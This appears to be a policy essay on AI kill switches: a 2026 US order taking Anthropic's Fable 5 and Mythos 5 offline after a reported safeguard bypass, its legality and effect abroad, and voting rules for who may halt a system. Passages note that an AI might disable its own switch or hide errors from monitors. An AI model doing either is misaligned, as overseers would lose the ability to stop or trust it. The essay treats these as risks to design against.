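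Supporters of a mandatory switch can answer that the danger of theft already exists. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers can turn them off, and so could a thief with the right passwords. A law could require developers to protect and test that ability. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so officials would have no switch of their own. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) counts this reliance on profit-driven companies as a limit of the bill, but it has a security advantage, because somebody who broke into the department's computers could forge an order but could not stop the model directly.

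The agent that shut down for a stranger with a borrowed display name showed that forged orders are a serious risk. Perez proposes that every stop command carry proof of who sent it and of that person's authority to order that particular measure. The checks and the halting mechanism should operate independently of the AI system, so that the system cannot disable the switch or decide whether to obey. This would also solve the problem of the locked-out operators in the Washington Examiner's scenario, provided that the system could not reach the passwords for the switch.

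Whether the switch is worth its risk depends on how often it would prevent a disaster and how often attackers would trigger it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year the switch has a 1% chance of preventing a $200 billion disaster through a halt that costs $6 billion. The switch is then worth about $1.9 billion a year. If a successful attack also caused a $6 billion halt, one success about every three years would cancel that benefit. But if attackers waited for a war or a severe cold spell and the halt cost $60 billion, one success in about thirty years would be enough.

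The checks on a halt command should become stricter as the halt becomes larger. An attacker who could only hold back the grid system's commands for half an hour would gain very little, so a single engineer's password may be enough protection. A full shutdown needs much stronger proof that the command is authorized, and there may not be time to check it in an emergency.

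## May one state switch off a system that other countries use?

The AI Kill Switch Act would be an American law, but many people who rely on the systems it covers live elsewhere. In the scenario, the developer is a foreign company, so the developer's home government could stop the country's payments, freight and grid control without asking anyone there. The United States did something similar in June 2026, when it forced two AI models offline worldwide, though that case was milder because no country's electricity depended on them.

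### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it to defend their own systems. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

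Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios.

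The officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The deadline passed, and the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., a little under five hours later. The 90-minute deadline that many reports mention therefore applied to the telephone demand, not the written order.

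The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States or on its own staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the bypass had made a "cyber weapon" usable.

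Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the most serious result in Amazon's report. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some officials came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading.

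Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the reported results were harmless, but they do not fully answer the government's worry. An official could reasonably ask what else the same bypass might unlock, given what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, but admitted that somebody probably would one day.

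### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and the talks took more than two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

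Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the models had to go offline.

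Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments Anthropic made in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing the government, so it had a reason to stress these gaps, but they matter to anyone who builds a service on the models.

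The order cut off everyone's access to the models at the same time, but the government restored access to Mythos 5 for Americans first. Foreign organisations that had used it were still waiting for access on 30 June. The new classifier does not explain this difference, because it was a safeguard for Fable 5.

### An export with nothing shipped

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June.

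The letter cited a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence services and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both require an export. When a user in Finland sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on servers that Anthropic uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

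The government could answer that access gives away more than it seems to, because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, who considered the legal framework plausible on its face, suggests a better argument, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But the order applied to the models as a whole, whatever anyone asked them.

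The order's scope is another weak point, since it reached a nurse in Canada while the military intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the steps that the statute on emerging technology requires, including interagency consultation and public notice (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such letters did not need one. He denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had assessed the risk itself.

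Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. No judge ruled on the order, though a ruling might have settled some of these questions. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has tools to limit a model's spread.

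Officials probably treated foreigners differently from Americans because of the law, not because they wanted to cut off allies. Christakis notes that they first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users, including Americans. No statute clearly allowed them to order that, but export law let them act against foreigners within hours. Foreigners, who could not vote in American elections, therefore had the weakest legal protection.

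### What stopped working

The practical damage seems to have been small. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so hardly any company could have dismissed staff or rebuilt its services around it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes switching to one of them as a way to keep a business going, though the law firm warned that some companies might first have to check the replacement against their own rules or promises to customers.

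Some services did lose the model at once. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, which gives software developers access to many AI models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know whether access would return. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to emphasize its losses, and it had managed without Fable 5 until that week.

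British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but Nolan (2026), who quotes him in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, gives no example of a patient whose care suffered. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations cut off. It also reports that Anthropic had been discussing access with ENISA days earlier, so the agency may have lost a tool it was about to get.

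The most serious loss was probably to organisations using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software before criminals did. Every weakness they would have repaired in those weeks stayed open longer. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and doing so would be hard because a company seldom knows which attack an earlier repair would have prevented.

The result would have been very different if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. More than a third of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used at least one of them. Customers might also have had little claim on the company. Spencer Fane notes that typical contracts give customers a credit for a short outage and a right to leave after a very long one, but the suspension fell between the two.

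### Was the order legitimate?

The government had a respectable case for acting on 12 June. A company with deep knowledge of the technology had warned it about a model that anyone could use. If the warning was right, foreign intelligence services could have exploited the bypass within hours. Officials asked Anthropic to act voluntarily before issuing an order. Unlike the chief executives of Amazon and Anthropic, the person who signed the order served an elected president.

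The bypass alone could not justify taking Mythos 5 away from selected organisations, because Anthropic had already given them a version with fewer safeguards. But there was a separate concern about who had access. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan cite, reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Having approved the original list, the government could fairly want to check the longer one, though it could have done so without cutting off everyone else.

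The government had good reason to keep the bypass secret, but no good reason to keep the regulation behind the order secret. The letter also gave Anthropic no details of the danger, so the company had to infer from Amazon's report what it was supposed to fix. It is unclear how much expert judgement went into the decision. Kessler pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, while the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had no part in the decision.

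The government could have issued a milder order, telling Anthropic to block all of Fable 5's security-related functions until it had a better classifier but letting the rest of the model keep running. Some dangerous requests might still have got through, since the dispute was about whether such filters worked. But lawyers and teachers who never asked Fable 5 about software security could have kept using it.

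Officials also took no action against other developers' models, even those that could produce the results in Amazon's report. One official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos. Later in June, OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers at the government's request, which suggests that the concern went beyond Anthropic. But the Pentagon dispute was still in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials blamed Anthropic for not taking the matter seriously. The officials may have meant only that Anthropic's refusal left them no choice, but an order that depends on a company's attitude is hard to distinguish from a punishment.

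On this evidence, the government had a defensible reason to act quickly but used a poor procedure. The urgency excuses some of the faults on the first evening, but not that a published legal basis, an end date and an independent review were all still missing two weeks later.

### People with no vote and no appeal

An American who objected to the order could complain to a member of Congress, and four members did demand an explanation. People in London or Tokyo had no representative who could question Lutnick. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The EU had to negotiate with Washington over access to a private company's product.

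One view is that foreigners had no right to be consulted. Anthropic is an American company, and a state is responsible for dangers that start on its territory. A cyberattack that used Fable 5 could have hit a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio, so the order may have protected the people it cut off. A government that had to consult 190 others first would act too late.

Political philosophers have debated a similar question about national borders. Arash Abizadeh wrote in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce outsiders as well as citizens, so a democratic state owes both groups a say in them. David Miller replied in 2010 that closing a border is usually not coercion, because it prevents people from doing one thing but leaves them other choices. On Miller's view, the June order did little wrong to foreigners, because they could use Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. His reply would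 be much weaker in the scenario. If a foreign government switches off the only system that can clear a country's payments, people there have no other choice, and the foreign government could demand almost anything to switch it back on.

In 2013 the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti took a position between these two, arguing that governments hold their power partly in trust for humanity. They may put their own citizens first, but they must consider how their decisions affect foreigners, listen to them, and accommodate them when this requires no sacrifice. Telling allied governments the legal basis of the June order would have required almost none. Exempting British hospitals might have required more, since each exemption would have given somebody another way to misuse the models.

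A government that ignores losses abroad will also make bad decisions about when to halt a system. Suppose the developer's home country bears $1 billion of the $6 billion cost of halting in the earlier invented example. If the whole $200 billion disaster would happen at home, the government will halt the system when the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%, although the right threshold for all countries together is 3%. If only $10 billion of the disaster would happen at home, it will wait until the chance exceeds 10%. Countries that use a foreign system may therefore need a way to demand a halt as well as protection against one.

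In June, foreigners had some accidental protection because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality. American companies lost access to the models too, and an American company sued. A developer that learns to verify nationality could obey the next such order without disrupting service for Americans. The foreigners cut off would then have to rely on American voters who had not noticed the shutdown.

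### Europe's reaction

The European Commission accepted that such models raised serious security concerns. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier added that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote in a post that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). French politicians from the far left to the far right called for more support for European AI.

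The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, treats the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared. It groups the order with American sanctions that cut off Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, from American digital services. The council also mentions Adobe's withdrawal from Venezuela in 2019, but that example is weaker because Adobe obtained a US licence before its deadline and kept serving customers there.

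The council believed that Washington had deliberately targeted users outside the United States, partly to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling the models. Christakis disagrees, because a government that wanted to keep the models for Americans would not have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from Americans as well. His reading fits the events of 12 June better. Whatever officials intended, one government was able to take a model away from the whole world in an evening, and Christakis too regards that as a real danger.

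Nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which deals with foreign cut-offs. It would sort cloud and AI services for public bodies into four levels according to how well they resist foreign control. Requirements for the upper two levels would include European control of the supplier and data storage in Europe. Virkkunen said the aim was to ensure nobody could activate a kill switch, and that American companies would find it difficult to reach level three, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

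Most public services would need only level one or two, which Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes as open to American suppliers. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The act would therefore have changed little in June. It concerns what public bodies buy, while most users of Fable 5 were private companies and individuals. In the scenario, it might protect a publicly owned grid operator but not a private payments company. However, Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes that the Commission could later extend the duty to assess such risks.

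Keeping data in Europe does not solve the problem by itself because, as the French council points out, an American supplier with servers in France could still have to obey an American order. The requirement of European control is the part of the proposal that would make a difference, but few European companies can yet meet it with an AI model as capable as the American ones.

### Russia's web addresses and Russia's banks

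Two decisions from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine show other ways to handle a request to cut off a foreign country. On 28 February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru. This would have made websites under those domains very hard to reach, which Ukraine argued would limit Russian propaganda.

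ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working and that its globally agreed policies did not let it disconnect a country on its own. He also thought Russians needed broad access to the internet to find reliable information. ICANN had good reason to fear that disconnecting one country would bring requests from every country at war, and that states would respond by building separate address systems.

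SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. It describes itself as neutral, but it has to obey EU law. On 1 March 2022 all 27 EU governments agreed to bar seven Russian banks from the network, and SWIFT disconnected them on 12 March. The governments at first spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because European countries used them to pay for Russian gas and oil.

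| | Russian domains, 2022 | Russian banks on SWIFT, 2022 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | ICANN, which refused | 27 EU governments | US Commerce Department |
| Public legal basis | No policy allowed it | A published EU regulation | None until the press obtained the letter |
| Time to prepare | Not applicable | Ten days | Less than five hours |
| Who lost the service | Nobody | Seven named banks and their customers | All users of both models |

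The SWIFT decision followed a much better procedure than the other cut-off. The excluded banks could read the law and ask an EU court to annul it, and other banks had time to settle payments with them. But ordinary Russians who banked with VTB had no vote on the decision. The EU also had more time to prepare, because it was punishing a government for a war, not responding to a fault that might do harm that night.

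The treatment of Sberbank shows how governments weigh the effects of a cut-off. European leaders took great care over a halt that would have left their own citizens without heating, but nobody had to take the same care over Russian savers. If the developer's home country in the scenario also ran its own power grid on the system, it would probably find a way to halt the system gently.

A state can sometimes pressure a network based in another country. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after the United States restored sanctions that European governments opposed. SWIFT was a Belgian company under EU law, but it could not easily ignore a country whose banks and currency were so important to its members.

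### Notice, joint decisions, treaties and substitutes

The easiest improvement would be to warn other governments before a shutdown. Christakis criticises the United States for not even notifying its allies in June. In the scenario, a few hours' warning would let the grid operator call in everyone who can still balance the grid by hand. But somebody could leak the warning, and an attacker could exploit the fault before the system is switched off.

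The International Health Regulations let a state close its border to travellers during an outbreak before explaining why. If the measure goes further than the World Health Organization recommends, the state must report it and the reasons for it within 48 hours. A similar rule for AI would suit urgent faults. Many governments ignored the health rule during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a duty to explain needs some consequences for states that ignore it.

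Joint decisions would give people abroad more influence, since their own governments would take part. The 27 EU governments agreed on SWIFT within a week of the invasion, but they have often taken much longer over other sanctions, because any one government can delay a decision that must be unanimous. Such a delay would be too long if a power grid were about to fail. The developer's home government could therefore be allowed to switch the system off alone, but need its partners' agreement to keep it off for more than a few days. It would have to show those partners its evidence, which is possible among allies but much harder if the system's users include a country it suspects of spying.

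A treaty could set such duties in advance. It might require a state to treat foreign and domestic users alike, keep essential services running in a limited form where that is safe, and let foreign deployers challenge a halt in its courts. Trade agreements already restrict some discrimination against foreign customers and suppliers, with exceptions for national security. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that it could review whether a state had met the conditions for using such an exception. The United States rejects this view, and the organisation's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that believes its security is at stake may break a treaty anyway, but an official with 90 minutes to act is more likely to remember the allies if a written procedure requires a call to them.

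National substitutes would remove a foreign state's power to switch the system off, but they would be very expensive. Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology from outside, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Commission's wider plan for chips, data centres, AI and software assumes about €422 billion of investment over ten years. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested smaller models that need less computing capacity. Other researchers doubt that Europe can compete and would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

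A substitute also passes the problem on to other countries. If France and Germany built a system that Moldova's banks came to depend on, Moldovans would have no vote in either country. A country too small to build its own system will depend on a foreign government whatever it does. It has the most bargaining power before it lets its own clerks and grid engineers go, so that is the time to insist on notice of any shutdown, a transition period and a right to be heard.

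## How many people should have to agree to a halt?

In the scenario, the engineers, the developer, the national government and the government of the developer's home country could each stop the system. If each is allowed to act alone, one mistaken decision to halt will stop it. If all of them must agree, it may keep running even when nearly everybody can see that it is dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

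In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as one example of the unilateralist's curse, which is that an action will be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone.

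In the model, any one of several people can start an initiative, and its value to the public is the same whoever starts it. Nobody knows that value. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so no individual is biased for or against acting. But the initiative goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero, so the decision rests with the person who made that estimate, usually the one who overestimated the most.

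The true value of a halt is the harm it would prevent minus the harm it would do. Suppose this value is −1, so the halt is a bad idea, and people estimate it with independent errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person would then wrongly want a halt about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% with four people and about 58% with five.

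More generally, let *q* now stand for each person's chance of wrongly wanting a halt, and suppose that *n* people judge independently. All of them get it right with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one mistaken halt is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If forty engineers can each stop the system, and each independently has a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them will. Better training would reduce that risk, and so would letting fewer of them act alone.

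### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who share a power like this should be less willing to use it alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

One option is for the grid engineer to show her colleagues what she has seen before she acts, since they may know of a harmless explanation. But this takes time, and she may not know who else can stop the system. People also often still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence.

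Another way, which needs no communication, is for the engineer to ask herself what it would mean if she were the only one who wanted a halt. It would mean that several competent colleagues had looked at similar evidence and decided against it, which suggests that she is overestimating the danger. Careful bidders reason similarly at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one version of the model, each person should act only if they estimate the initiative's value to be above 0.54, rather than above zero, when two people share the power, and above 1 when four do.

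Bostrom and colleagues concede that few people could do this calculation in practice. The calculation also works only if the others have looked at the evidence and made up their minds. If they are asleep, or if each thinks somebody else has dealt with the problem, as the riders at Davis station may have thought, she can learn nothing from their inaction.

The last way is for people to keep their own opinions but let a rule decide who acts. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to overestimating danger. More sensible rules are to follow the law, to hold a majority vote or, if there is no time for a vote, to act only if a majority would probably agree. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause lasted until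 a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February. They could take months because people didn't depend on the research to receive their wages or electricity.

### Five people with keys

A *k*-of-*n* rule requires at least *k* of *n* named people to agree before a halt takes effect. Suppose five people hold keys to the system and judge independently. In this invented example, each has a 10% chance of wrongly wanting a halt when the system is safe and a 70% chance of recognising the danger when it is dangerous.

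| Keys needed | Chance of a false halt when the system is safe | Chance of a halt when the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

The figure for three keys and a real danger is about 84%, the sum of the chances that exactly three people (30.9%), four people (36.0%) or five people (16.8%) recognise the danger.

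If any one of five key-holders can halt the system, and an odd reading makes them consider a halt once a month, the country will have about five needless halts a year. Requiring all five to agree almost eliminates needless halts, but because any one of them can then block a halt, the system keeps running in 83% of the cases in which it is dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that the unilateralist's curse also arises in reverse, when any one member of a group can block what the others want. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution that all the others support.

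No rule prevents both halting the system when it should run and running it when it should be halted, because the number of people needed to halt it also determines how many can block a halt. If three of five must agree to stop the system, any three can keep it running by refusing.

The best number of keys depends on how likely the danger was before anyone voted and on what each error costs. In the earlier invented example, a halt cost $6 billion and prevented a $200 billion disaster. At those figures, three of five is the cheapest rule if the chance of a real danger is between about 0.1% and 1.7%. Between 1.7% and 26%, two of five is cheaper, because missing a disaster is so much worse than halting needlessly. For a serious warning, then, a simple majority probably requires one key too many. Unanimity makes sense only when the danger is extremely unlikely.

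### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

A vote counts a slight worry the same as near certainty, so the key-holders can do better by pooling what they know. If their errors are normally distributed, as in the model, and they average their estimates instead of voting, false halts fall to 0.2% and the group stops 88% of real dangers. Both figures are better than under the three-of-five rule. If the group accepts the same 0.9% of false halts as under that rule, it can stop 95% of real dangers.

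The calculation assumes that people report their estimates honestly and that their errors are independent. Discussion can undermine this. If a confident director speaks first and the others adjust their views to match, the group effectively has only one opinion. Each key-holder should therefore write down their judgement before the discussion starts.

Key-holders can also make the same error because they rely on the same source. Suppose that half the time all five look at one display and reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, and that the rest of the time they judge independently as before. If one key is enough, false halts fall from 41% to 25%, since there are fewer separate chances for a mistake. But under the three-of-five rule, false halts rise from 0.9% to 5.4%, and the share of real dangers stopped falls from 84% to 77%. If all five always reached the same conclusion, every rule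 would produce 10% false halts and stop 70% of real dangers.

Key-holders are likely to make the same errors about an AI system, because they may all depend on records that the system produces. A model that hides its errors from the programs monitoring it would mislead five key-holders as easily as one. Giving them different evidence would help more than adding a sixth key-holder. For example, one could read the temperature of the transmission lines directly from sensors while another examined the model's internal records.

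### Is acting alone usually a good thing?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam. Most of the officials with access to it presumably thought it should stay secret, so he would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

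*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, acknowledged the principle's problems more openly. It noted that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. It also raised the concern that the principle would help already powerful groups coordinate. Members of a criminal cartel, for instance, could use it to keep one another in line.

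The paper offers two main replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong. The curse may also have done good in the past by offsetting an even stronger pressure to conform. If that pressure still exists, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the pressure still exists. People go along with their group out of loyalty, instinct or fear of punishment, and it is hard to find a better way of doing things. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis.

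These examples are hard to apply to a halt. The model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about the facts, whereas Tubman's opponents wanted to keep people enslaved. The post also lists Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. He was right, but his decision was closer to vetoing an action than to starting one. His case supports letting one person block a drastic action at least as well as it supports letting one person order it.

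One reply to the post recommends that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally." This advice would suit key-holders well, since a vote adds little if they all think alike.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. By the same reasoning, an engineer can be quick to order a brief halt if somebody competent will soon review it. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says future AI involves all three. He was writing about people who release a technology, but the same three conditions apply to people who halt it.

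Key-holders seem to face strong pressure not to order a halt, much like pilots, who abandon only about 3% of unstable landings. If key-holders were equally reluctant, a one-of-five rule would stop only 14% of real dangers, and a three-of-five rule about one in 4,000. The comparison is rough, because most unstable landings end safely, but it suggests that 70% may be far too optimistic. An authority should run drills to find out how often its key-holders use their keys before it decides how many must agree.

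### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

Blockchain services provide useful evidence about rules for how many people must agree to a halt, because their programs enforce the number of keys required and leave a public record. These services hold money, so mistakenly halting one usually does less harm than mistakenly halting an AI system that runs a power grid.

MakerDAO, now called Sky, issues Dai, a digital currency backed by other assets and designed to stay worth one dollar. Holders of its MKR tokens vote on how to run it. An emergency shutdown would have closed the whole system and let people exchange each Dai for a share of the assets. MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* warned that this share might be worth more or less than a dollar.

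Token holders could order a shutdown by an ordinary vote, but a minority could also force one by depositing 50,000 MKR. The deposit requirement worked like a *k*-of-*n* rule that counted tokens instead of people. According to Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, the minority route was meant for emergencies such as a critical software fault or a malicious majority taking over the voting. Such a majority would be unlikely to vote for a shutdown.

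Anyone who deposited tokens lost them for good, even if the shutdown never happened. The other holders could vote to replace them, but had no duty to. This discouraged people from triggering a shutdown on a whim, but it also discouraged honest people from depositing first. While deposits were still short of the threshold, the majority could see them and disarm the mechanism, and the first depositors would have lost their tokens without causing a shutdown. Sky therefore advised depositors to find allies beforehand and preferably to hide how many tokens they had committed. A process that depends on secrecy is hard to reconcile with giving public reasons for a halt.

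A price also fails to deter somebody who expects to profit. Suppose the deposit cost $50 million, and a speculator who had bet on the token's price falling would earn $80 million from a shutdown. The speculator would have good reason to pay, while a holder who only wanted to protect the public would get nothing back. In *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022), MakerDAO's developers proposed increasing the threshold from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR. This would make both attacks and honest rescues more expensive.

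The shutdown mechanism also had a fault that might have let a malicious majority keep some power after the shutdown meant to stop it. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) proposed an urgent repair so that a shutdown would end voters' control over three more of the system's programs.

The emergency shutdown no longer works. In May 2025, Sky proposed disabling it by setting the number of tokens required to trigger it to infinity (Sky, 2025), and its documentation now lists the mechanism as deprecated. Sky presented the change as one step in replacing MKR with a new voting token and gave no separate reason. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) offer another explanation, and both may be right. They see the change as a sign that such drastic options are hard to maintain, because somebody might trigger them maliciously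 and winding up the whole system takes so much coordination.

The same proposal added a tool that lets voters cancel a decision during the waiting period before it takes effect, which was then 48 hours. That helps if voters change their minds, but a malicious majority would not cancel its own decision, so the tool does not replace the protection the minority lost. Elem and Talmon also found that no major blockchain service had carried out a full shutdown by vote during a crisis, so nobody knows how well one would have worked.

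### Halts that lapse

Lido, a service through which people earn rewards on the cryptocurrency ether, imposes a different penalty on key-holders who halt a program. According to Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee can pause a program at once without waiting for a vote of all token holders, but doing so uses up its power over that program until a full vote restores it. The committee cannot choose how long the pause lasts, take any money or restart the program. A malicious committee could therefore disrupt each program assigned to it only once, while an honest committee loses only the power it has just used.

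The pause ends automatically after 21 days unless the token holders extend it. The proposal for Lido's *CircuitBreaker* bases this period on the time the voters need. A vote takes five days and may have to be repeated if too few people take part, and a mandatory delay adds at least four days. That makes 14 days, and Lido added a week for analysis and preparation.

An authority that wants short halts therefore needs a body that can confirm them quickly. People waiting to withdraw an investment may be able to tolerate a 21-day pause, but stopping a payment system for that long would exhaust nearly every reserve. If a panel on call could meet within half an hour, an engineer's halt would need to last only until then.

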